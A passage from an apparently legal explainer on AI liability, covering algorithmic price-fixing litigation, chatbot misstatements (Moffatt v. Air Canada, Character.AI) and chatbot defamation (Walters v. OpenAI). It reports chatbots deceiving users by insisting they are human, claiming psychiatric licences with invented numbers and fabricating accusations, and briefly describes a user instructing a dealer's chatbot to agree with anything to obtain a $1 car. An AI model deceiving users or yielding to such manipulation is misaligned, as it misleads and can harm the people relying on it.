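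The allegations about what each hotel knew better support the existence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The guests alleged that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on its rivals' private data, and that its rivals understood this too. A hotel acting alone would not normally want competitors to benefit from its current occupancy figures, but it might accept this if it expected them to contribute their own data and follow the resulting prices. The guests also quoted a former Cendyn executive who had urged hotels in a trade publication to avoid a "race to the bottom", and they alleged that Cendyn had led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

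A hotel can know that its rivals share their data without knowing that they will follow the recommended prices. The Third Circuit relied on the 90% acceptance rate and the limits on overrides to find it plausible that each hotel could count on the others to follow them. At trial, the guests would probably need evidence that the hotels knew how often their rivals accepted the recommendations, or at least that Cendyn had told them. Without that evidence, each hotel could argue that it followed the software because it worked.

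The hotels also pointed out that they had signed up at different times between 2004 and 2018, which hardly suggests a coordinated decision. The court answered that the parallel conduct was their continued use of the software after mid-2018 and the way their prices then moved. It added that a program that adapts to new data might become a means of collusion years after a hotel first installed it. Both points are reasonable, but on this reasoning a firm could become part of an unlawful arrangement without making any new decision, so it matters what the firm learned while using the software.

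### Bob and the spreadsheet

The Third Circuit ended with a comparison that Maureen Ohlhausen made in 2017, when she was acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She imagined "a guy named Bob" who collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tells them all what to charge. She reasoned that if the law would not let Bob do this, it probably should not let an algorithm do it either. By that reasoning, automation does not change the legal test. But the guests would still have to prove that Rainmaker did what Bob does, and the judges said they drew no conclusions about how the software works.

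The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, warned that the guests' theory could make ordinary business tools unlawful. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel, or retailers by reading the same market survey. The court took the warning seriously but said these firms would be using their tools separately. The guests, by contrast, alleged that Cendyn turned private data from each hotel into recommended prices, which took effect automatically, and that each hotel was confident the others would not undercut it.

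This answer works well for spreadsheets but leaves harder cases undecided. Suppose every hotel in a town uses a program that reads only its rivals' advertised prices, and all of them accept its suggestions. The hotels share no private data, yet each may be as confident that the others will not cut their rates as if they had. A vendor could also train its software on all its customers' past data and run a separate copy for each customer. The court's reasoning does not establish how much mixing of data would be enough.

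### How far the two rulings conflict

The two cases involved the same vendor and much the same software, but the courts had different claims in front of them.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another, using Cendyn as a hub |
| Confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another | Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' data to advise each of them |
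| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Overrides | Only for employees with permission | Only for employees with permission, in extreme circumstances, with each hotel scored on its use |
| Result | Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal | Third Circuit revived the case |

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, argue that the opposite results on such similar facts could lead the Supreme Court to review the issue. They note that the Justice Department has supported the plaintiffs' side in algorithmic pricing cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But they concede that the Supreme Court may prefer to wait for a case with established facts, or for more appeals courts to rule.

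The conflict is narrower than the results suggest. Bea accepted that the Las Vegas hotels would "undoubtedly" have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, but he did not need to decide whether they had agreed. A complaint like the Atlantic City one might well survive in the Ninth Circuit.

The two courts do differ in how suspicious they are of pricing software. Bea described it as a tool that helps a hotel compete. The Third Circuit stressed its potential for collusion, although its opinion also cites economists who found that better forecasts can tempt a firm to undercut its rivals. Kully and Kadoura (2026) point out in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* that the judges took some of their observations about such software from outside the complaint, and expect future plaintiffs to have an easier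 time if other courts do the same.

Neither ruling decides whether any hotel fixed prices. The Atlantic City guests only had to allege enough to support a reasonable expectation of finding evidence of an agreement, and the court acknowledged that they would face a higher burden later. It sent the case back to the trial court. In August 2026, Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

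### RealPage and Yardi

The most extensive litigation concerns rental housing. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants in many cities have sued both RealPage and landlords who use its software. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss the tenants' main case. As Kully and Kadoura recount, he thought the most persuasive evidence of an agreement was that each landlord had given RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage would require the same from competing landlords and use all of it to recommend rents. But he declined to treat the alleged arrangement as unlawful *per se*, so the tenants would also have to show that it harmed competition.

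A federal judge in Washington State was stricter in 2024, holding in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* that the *per se* rule applied and letting the case go ahead. Tenants alleged that Yardi, another supplier of software to landlords, compiled landlords' sensitive data to calculate the rents each would charge. Both judges found that the tenants had plausibly alleged an agreement, but they disagreed about whether software recommendations resemble traditional price fixing closely enough for the court to apply the rule without examining their effects.

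Evidence about how the software works can defeat such a case. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California state judge ruled for Yardi in 2025 without a trial, because the evidence did not show that its program used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. If an alleged conspiracy depends on the software pooling competitors' data, lawyers can test much of the claim by examining the program's code. A landlord's mistaken belief that the vendor was pooling data might still be evidence of the landlord's intentions, but it would be weak evidence that competitors had coordinated through the software.

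The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the terms described in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), RealPage would stop feeding current or forward-looking data from competing landlords into its software. It could still use data that were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases, and a court-approved monitor would check compliance. Older data can help the software estimate demand, but they reveal much less about what competitors charge today. The settlement restricts the data but does not address intent, since RealPage admitted nothing and the government did not have to prove an agreement.

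Landlords have settled too. By October 2025, the Tennessee judge had given preliminary approval to 26 settlements with tenants, worth a total of $141.8 million, according to Patterson Belknap. The landlords agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in recommendations to competitors. RealPage denied the tenants' claims and said that its customers could always reject a recommendation, which might be to lower rents as well as to raise them. A jury was due to hear the District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported that the judge had cancelled that date.

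### When reading a message counts as taking part

European Union law bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competing but stop short of an agreement. The leading case on shared software, *Eturas* (2016), concerned an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used.

In 2009 Eturas, the operator, sent the agencies a message through the system's internal mail saying that discounts on online bookings would be limited to 3%. It then changed the software to apply the limit. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and a Lithuanian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether sending it was enough to make them participants.

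The Court of Justice held that a court cannot presume that an agency read a message merely because it was sent, since that would conflict with the presumption of innocence. But a court can infer that the agency knew about the message from other objective and consistent evidence, as long as the agency has a chance to rebut that inference, for example by showing that it did not open that part of the system.

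If an agency knew what the message said, the court can presume that it took part in the concerted practice. The agency can rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself from the plan, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence that it did not take part, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the limit. A clear objection to the administrator may count as public distancing, because an agency might not know who else received the message.

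An agency could therefore be liable because it knew about the limit, said nothing and kept using the system, even if it never spoke to a competitor. *Eturas* looks stricter than *Gibson*, where Bea wrote that the hotels' awareness of one another's use of the software would not be enough, but the facts differed. The travel agencies had received notice of a specific restriction on price, whereas the Las Vegas hotels allegedly knew only that their rivals had bought the same product. The Atlantic City allegations fall in between. A European court might presume participation if a hotel had read material explaining that Cendyn combined everyone's data and that its clients nearly always followed the recommendations. Advice about avoiding price wars would be weaker evidence, because it is much vaguer than a 3% limit.

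### New state laws

California, New York and Connecticut have recently passed laws on shared pricing software. They differ in how much a plaintiff or the state must show about the user's state of mind.

| State | Conduct covered | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| California | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade | The shared commitment needed for an agreement |
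| California | Using or distributing one while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price or terms | None stated, though coercion usually involves deliberate pressure |
| New York | Helping landlords agree not to compete, or setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates them | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Connecticut | Using software that analyses competitors' non-public data to set residential rents or occupancy levels | None stated |

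California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. Its provision on agreements largely restates existing law, while its ban on coercion applies even when nobody has agreed. The law covers tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It would not clearly cover separate programs that arrive at high prices with no shared vendor or data. Its biggest practical effect may come from a rule about complaints, which applies to all cases under California's main competition statute. Plaintiffs must allege a plausible agreement, but they do not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. That should help tenants and hotel guests whose evidence is consistent with both agreement and independent action.

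New York's law covers only residential rents. It defines the "coordinating function" of software as collecting information such as rents from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law, even if there is no proof of an agreement with other landlords. A landlord who knows that the program uses competitors' data, or who ignores obvious signs that it does, would gain little by arguing that it decided independently.

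Connecticut's law is the closest of the three to strict liability, since it does not mention knowledge or intent. But it covers only software that uses non-public competitor data, so a landlord could still use a program that relies on advertised rents.

New York's law took effect in December 2025, after RealPage had sued to block it. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls it the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that the state is banning advice and so violating the constitutional right to free speech. According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), the state replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use the recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

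On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision against landlords who set rents based on the software's recommendations. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* explains that she held the recommendations to be commercial speech even though software generates them. A state that restricts such speech must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal. She thought New York probably would not, but called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reported that the company urged her to stand by the ruling.

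A legislature that stops requiring proof of an agreement makes cases easier to win, but it also risks banning recommendations that landlords use independently. California's provision on agreements is probably safer from a free-speech challenge because it applies only when firms have conspired. Connecticut's ban resembles the blocked part of New York's law, but the state could argue that its ban targets collusion more closely because it focuses on competitors' private data.

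## Who is liable when a company's chatbot misleads a customer?

The company that put the chatbot on its website is usually liable, and the customer rarely has to prove that anyone meant to mislead. A misled customer can often choose between several legal claims, most of which depend on whether the company was careless, what it appeared to promise, or how an ordinary reader would understand the chatbot's answer. Deceit is the exception, because it depends on what somebody at the company knew or believed.

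### What happened in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the chatbot's answer, which was that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the date on the ticket.

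The answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada explained that it did not accept these requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

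Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped Air Canada, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

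Moffatt had no lawyer and never mentioned negligent misrepresentation, but Rivers treated the complaint as that kind of claim. It has five elements:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The airline's own bereavement page contradicted the chatbot.
- **Carelessness.** Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
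- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that Moffatt should have known better, but it is little evidence of how careful the airline had been. Judging that would require knowing how Air Canada prepared the chatbot's answers and how often it checked them against its policies, and the airline offered no evidence about either. Rivers more or less inferred carelessness from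 a wrong answer that the company had failed to explain.

An Air Canada representative had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges to this fare, subtracted the total from what he thought Moffatt had paid, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the payment to C$812.02. The damages should probably have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors.

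### How much the decision settles

*Moffatt* is weak authority, partly because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal is an online body that handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with an employee representing Air Canada and Moffatt representing themselves. Neither side presented the kind of legal argument or technical evidence that a larger claim would attract.

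Nobody explained what kind of chatbot Moffatt used. He used it in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been displaying an answer that a person had written in advance. In that case, the chatbot was effectively an out-of-date web page. A company with a modern chatbot could show that it had tested thousands of questions and corrected the errors it found. A court would then have to decide how many wrong answers are compatible with reasonable care, and *Moffatt* offers almost no guidance on that.

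### Other claims Moffatt might have made

The same facts could support four other kinds of claim, with different prospects.

| Claim | What Moffatt would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Somebody responsible for the answer knew it was false or did not care whether it was true | Apparently nobody knew what the chatbot was telling customers |
| Contract | A reasonable customer would have taken the answer as a promise and part of the deal | The airline's written terms might override it |
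| Consumer protection | The answer would probably mislead an ordinary customer | Some laws let only regulators or consumer groups sue, or require proof of loss |
| Product liability | A defective product caused harm, usually an injury or damage to property | Moffatt lost only money, and courts rarely treat words as products |

A deceit claim would probably have failed, because honest belief is a defence under *Derry v Peek*. The employees who wrote the bereavement page knew the policy, but there was no evidence that they knew the chatbot was contradicting it. Whoever ran the chatbot may have assumed it was accurate. Moffatt could have argued that the airline was reckless to use the chatbot without checking its accuracy, but poor testing does not prove indifference to the truth.

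A customer's complaint can change this. By February 8, 2023, at least one Air Canada employee knew that its chatbot's answer was misleading. If the airline had left the answer in place, someone who relied on it in March would have had a stronger claim in deceit. They would still have had to connect that employee's knowledge with the company's decision to keep the chatbot running. Most customers have little reason to claim deceit, since they can recover the same money without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Deceit is most useful when a contract excludes liability for careless statements, because courts are reluctant to let companies exclude liability for their own fraud.

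A contract claim looks more promising. The test is objective, so nobody at Air Canada needed to intend the promise. The answer appeared on the seller's own website before Moffatt bought the tickets, and it included a precise deadline, so it looks like a term of the sale. Moffatt would not have had to prove carelessness either, so even thorough testing would not have been a defence. The airline's best defence would have been its tariff, the published conditions that apply to its tickets. It tried this argument before the tribunal but never supplied the relevant text, and Rivers refused to accept its description of the tariff without it. A company that did supply the text might succeed with the same defence.

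Product liability is a poor fit when a customer loses a discount because of a chatbot's false statement. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) held that Character.AI, an app where users talk to customisable chatbot characters, could be a product if the claim arose from defects in its design, but did not extend this to the "ideas or expressions" in the app. A false statement about fares is expression, and although Moffatt could argue that the airline's chatbot had a design defect, perhaps because it had no connection to the airline's current policies, the complaint would still be about what the chatbot said.

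A product liability claim makes more sense when a chatbot's answer leads to physical harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice caused him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. His injury is the kind of damage such a claim covers, but he would face the same argument that words are not products.

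### Consumer law does not usually require intent

A German case shows that a company's state of mind can matter little in consumer law. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery business, over its website chatbot's answers. According to the law firm MME (2026), the chatbot described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held.

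In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a company to stop making misleading claims that its chatbot had given in its answers. The court treated the answers as the company's own misleading commercial acts and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. According to the judgment, the company called the answers an oversight and said it had dealt with the problem. It had shut down the chatbot but would not sign a formal promise not to repeat the claims.

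The oversight was no defence because German law does not require fault for this kind of order. A customer seeking damages under the same statute would have to show at least negligence. The judgment is not final, as the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the German ruling with *Moffatt* and finds early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages. Two decisions are limited evidence, but it is hard to see why a judge would apply a different standard. If a company could avoid liability by moving its fare rules from a web page into a chatbot, it would have a strong reason to do so.

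The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, takes a similar view. Its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this applies even when another firm designed or supplied the agent. The business therefore has to answer to the customer, but can try to recover its losses from the developer if their contract allows it. The guidance is not legally binding, but the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading practices, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains.

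In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, thinks this power may cover AI tools that mislead people. Most states have similar laws, and some let customers sue. Florida's law requires proof of a deceptive act, causation and actual damages, but not of intent to deceive. Moffatt's evidence would fit those requirements fairly well, since the chatbot's answer was misleading and Moffatt bought the tickets because of it.

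When a company makes false statements *about* its chatbot, a court can assess intent in the usual way, because people made the statements. Suppose an airline advertises that its chatbot "always quotes the right fare", although its own tests show an error in one answer out of 20. A court can ask what the marketing manager who wrote the advertisement and the colleague who had the test results knew. If the manager had seen the results, even a claim for deceit would be realistic.

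### Chatbots that claim to be human or licensed

Some chatbots make false claims about themselves. Megan Garcia (2025) told US senators that a Character.AI chatbot had presented itself to her son, Sewell Setzer, as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. Sewell died by suicide in 2024, at age 14, and Garcia sued Character.AI and Google that October. Her claims included one for deception under Florida's consumer law, and she alleged that the company had misled users into believing its characters were real people and that some were licensed mental health professionals.

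Because the claim resembled fraud, the Florida court required her to identify the misleading statements in detail, and in May 2025 it decided that she had. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. She also identified characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", whose descriptions mentioned expertise in particular treatments. The court did not require her to show that anyone at Character.AI intended these characters to deceive her son.

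The allegation that the characters seemed human was stronger than the one about licences. The judge accepted that Garcia had alleged Sewell believed the characters were real, but noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged he believed the mental health characters were licensed. The deception claim went ahead because the company had chosen to make its characters seem human, so the ruling only modestly supports future claims about false qualifications.

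In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the court should not have treated these statements as marketing. He describes a character's insistence that it is real as editorial content, and the therapist labels as closer to gameplay. His argument is persuasive for the character Sewell talked to most, a queen from *Game of Thrones*, because adults expect fictional characters to stay in role. It seems weaker for therapist characters, because somebody who describes their depression to a "psychologist" may be looking for real help, and a licence is a reason to trust the advice.

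No jury considered the deception claim. In January 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* adds that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The 2025 ruling therefore shows only that her allegations were detailed enough for the case to continue.

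Regulators have focused more on licences. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked authorities to investigate two services whose chatbots claimed to have professional licences and to keep users' conversations confidential. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act, which bans practising medicine or offering to practise it without a licence.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie's replies mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication would help, the chatbot replied that this was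 "within my remit as a Doctor". He then asked about her qualifications, and the chatbot claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania argues that Character.AI practised medicine unlawfully by allowing a character, Emilie, to hold itself out as a licensed doctor. The state does not allege that anyone at the company decided to impersonate a psychiatrist. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, and the company's model generates their replies. The provision the state relies on does not mention intent, and the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. Character.AI could answer with a version of Goldman's argument, that Emilie's description invites users to play a part. But Emilie gave a licence number to a person who had just described symptoms of depression,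 and an ordinary user could easily take that as fact.

Other sites have the same problem as Character.AI. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked for one. Models that play a doctor tend to make up whatever details a doctor would have, unless the developer prevents it.

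The Pennsylvania court does not appear to have decided the case, and Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, may not survive in its current form. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company's chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory problems. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but an exception for public regulators may let Pennsylvania continue. Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use of its chatbots, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On November 4 the bankruptcy court approved procedures for the sale, according to the company's *Chapter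 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

Some state legislatures have gone further and restricted AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. When the law prohibits a chatbot from providing therapy, a regulator can act without proving that a user mistook it for a human therapist.

### Do disclaimers protect the company?

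Many companies warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. Such a warning helps the company most against claims that depend on reasonable reliance. If the answer to Moffatt had ended with "we cannot refund fares after travel unless our bereavement page says so", Rivers might have found it unreasonable to buy the tickets without checking that page. A bare link was not enough, and a vague notice at the bottom of the screen probably would not be either, because a company that offers a chatbot to answer questions can hardly expect customers to ignore the answers.

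In consumer law, a disclaimer has to change the impression an ordinary customer would otherwise get. The CMA advises businesses to consider labelling an AI agent if customers might think they were dealing with a person. A label should work for an airline's help desk, but it works less well if the chatbot later denies being a chatbot, as Garcia alleged many Character.AI characters did. The Consumer Federation of America complained that the warnings on the two services it examined were inconsistent and disappeared quickly. If a user sees a general notice and the chatbot then says "yes, I am licensed", the two statements conflict, and the second is more specific and answers the user's question.

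### Tricking a chatbot into a promise

Sometimes the customer acts in bad faith. In 2023 a user instructed the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree with anything he said, then got it to accept his offer of $1 for a new Tahoe SUV. He would have had little chance of enforcing the bargain, because a reasonable buyer would not believe the dealer meant to sell a car for a dollar. Courts also generally do not let a buyer take advantage of an offer he knows is a mistake. A claim for misrepresentation would fail too, because he could not have reasonably relied on an answer he had dictated.

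Cases are harder to decide when the promise is generous but believable. A traveller might haggle honestly with an airline's chatbot and be offered 40% off. Airlines do hold sales like that, so the traveller could reasonably think the offer was real, and the airline chose to let software discuss prices. The chat transcript would be the best evidence, since it would show whether the traveller had asked for a discount or had given the chatbot instructions designed to make it malfunction.

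Companies may make a similar objection to the tests of medical chatbots. Pennsylvania's investigator has a good answer, because he used a character that was already on the site and asked what a careful patient would ask. The journalist's results are more mixed, because on some sites the journalist had to create the doctor by writing a description. The software still produced the false licence number, but the company could say that this user, at least, knew the doctor was invented.

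## Can a chatbot's false statement about a person be defamation?

A chatbot's false statement about a person can be defamation if someone other than the victim reads it and could reasonably take it as fact. In the United States, the victim must also show that the company behind the chatbot was at fault, and nobody seems to have won damages on that basis yet. German courts have ordered xAI and Google to stop spreading false statements generated by their AI tools, which they can do without finding the companies at fault.

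### Fault without an author

For centuries, English and American courts treated defamation almost as strict liability. A newspaper that printed a false accusation by honest mistake still had to pay damages. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, and it later extended that rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it barred states from imposing liability without fault even when the plaintiff is a private person, who now usually has to prove negligence.

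These rules assume that somebody wrote or approved the statement. A public figure must show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that this person knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. A chatbot generates its answer in seconds for a single reader, and nobody at the company sees it first. In a spoofing case, a court can examine the cancellation rule a trader asked for, but when a chatbot defames someone, the wrong consists entirely of a false sentence that no person chose. Defamation is therefore probably the clearest test of how the law handles missing intent.

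Section 230, a US statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues that it does not protect AI companies from defamation claims over chatbot output, because the company's own software generates the words.

### What ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl

Mark Walters hosts two national radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a campaign group. On May 3, 2023, Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

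Riehl first pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl entered the link again and got an invented story about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. He tried the link a third time and asked, "can you read this". ChatGPT answered yes, named Mark Walters as the defendant and made up a paragraph of the complaint about him. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

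OpenAI had warned Riehl about errors when he signed up, in its terms of use, and in a line below the text box, which said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked about news coverage of the case, the reply gave ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, long before the lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. He never published it. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts but could not reproduce the error.

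### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She rejected the defamation claim because of how a reader would have understood the output, because Walters had not proved fault, and because he could not recover damages. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her decision at length.

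Cason held that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it, because he had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". She also found that he had not believed the accusation. Much of this depends on what Riehl knew. He had the real complaint and knew that Walters did not manage the foundation's money, whereas an employer looking up Walters before hiring him would have had only the general warnings. Even Riehl may not have been sure throughout that the accusation was false. According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, he testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters.

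Cason's reliance on the warnings could affect many more cases. Goldman points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing. But a warning that appears beneath every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, suggests that as people come to rely on chatbots at work and in daily life, courts may find it harder to assume that users disbelieve what chatbots say.

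On negligence, Walters argued that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Cason replied that this amounted to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it had been. That reasoning would apply to any chatbot, but her finding that OpenAI had not been careless is narrower, because Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done and did not challenge OpenAI's expert. Another claimant could hire an expert to identify a safeguard that OpenAI should have used. Courts would need the same kind of evidence under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, which would have them judge how carefully a company designed its model. Goldman adds that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard for itself.

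Cason decided that Walters was a public figure and therefore also had to prove actual malice. She found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her as requiring awareness about "the specific challenged output itself". Nobody had told OpenAI about the accusation before Walters sued, so she did not have to decide whether a complaint would have made a difference.

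Cason also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Goldman thinks she implied that such efforts always rule out actual malice. That rule would be too broad, because a newspaper with excellent fact-checkers can still print a story that its editor knows is false.

The result on damages depended almost entirely on Walters's own conduct. He admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he told friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought. Georgia law also requires claimants to request a retraction before seeking punitive damages, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

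AEI, a think tank, defends the ruling because it encourages developers to reduce errors and journalists to check chatbot output. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters could have sued him, and a court could have asked what Riehl knew. That remedy does not help someone whose customers read the false statement in the chatbot's own output.

### Customers who believed the answer

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had seen in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though no government had ever sued it. Wolf River blamed Google's AI and sued Google in March 2025.

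If Wolf River can prove these allegations, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that the company lost contracts as a result. A local contractor is also less likely than a radio host to count as a public figure, so negligence may be enough. But Wolf River would still need the kind of expert evidence that Walters did not provide, because the cancelled contracts do not show that Google was careless. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a mid-2025 dispute over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. No judge seems to have decided yet whether the statements were defamatory.

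An earlier American case, over AI output that merged two people's biographies, went to private arbitration in October 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Arbitration does not set a precedent, though it may compensate a victim.

### Robby Starbuck's lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, an activist who opposes corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta, alleging that its AI had said he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement does not establish that Meta was liable, and at that point no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

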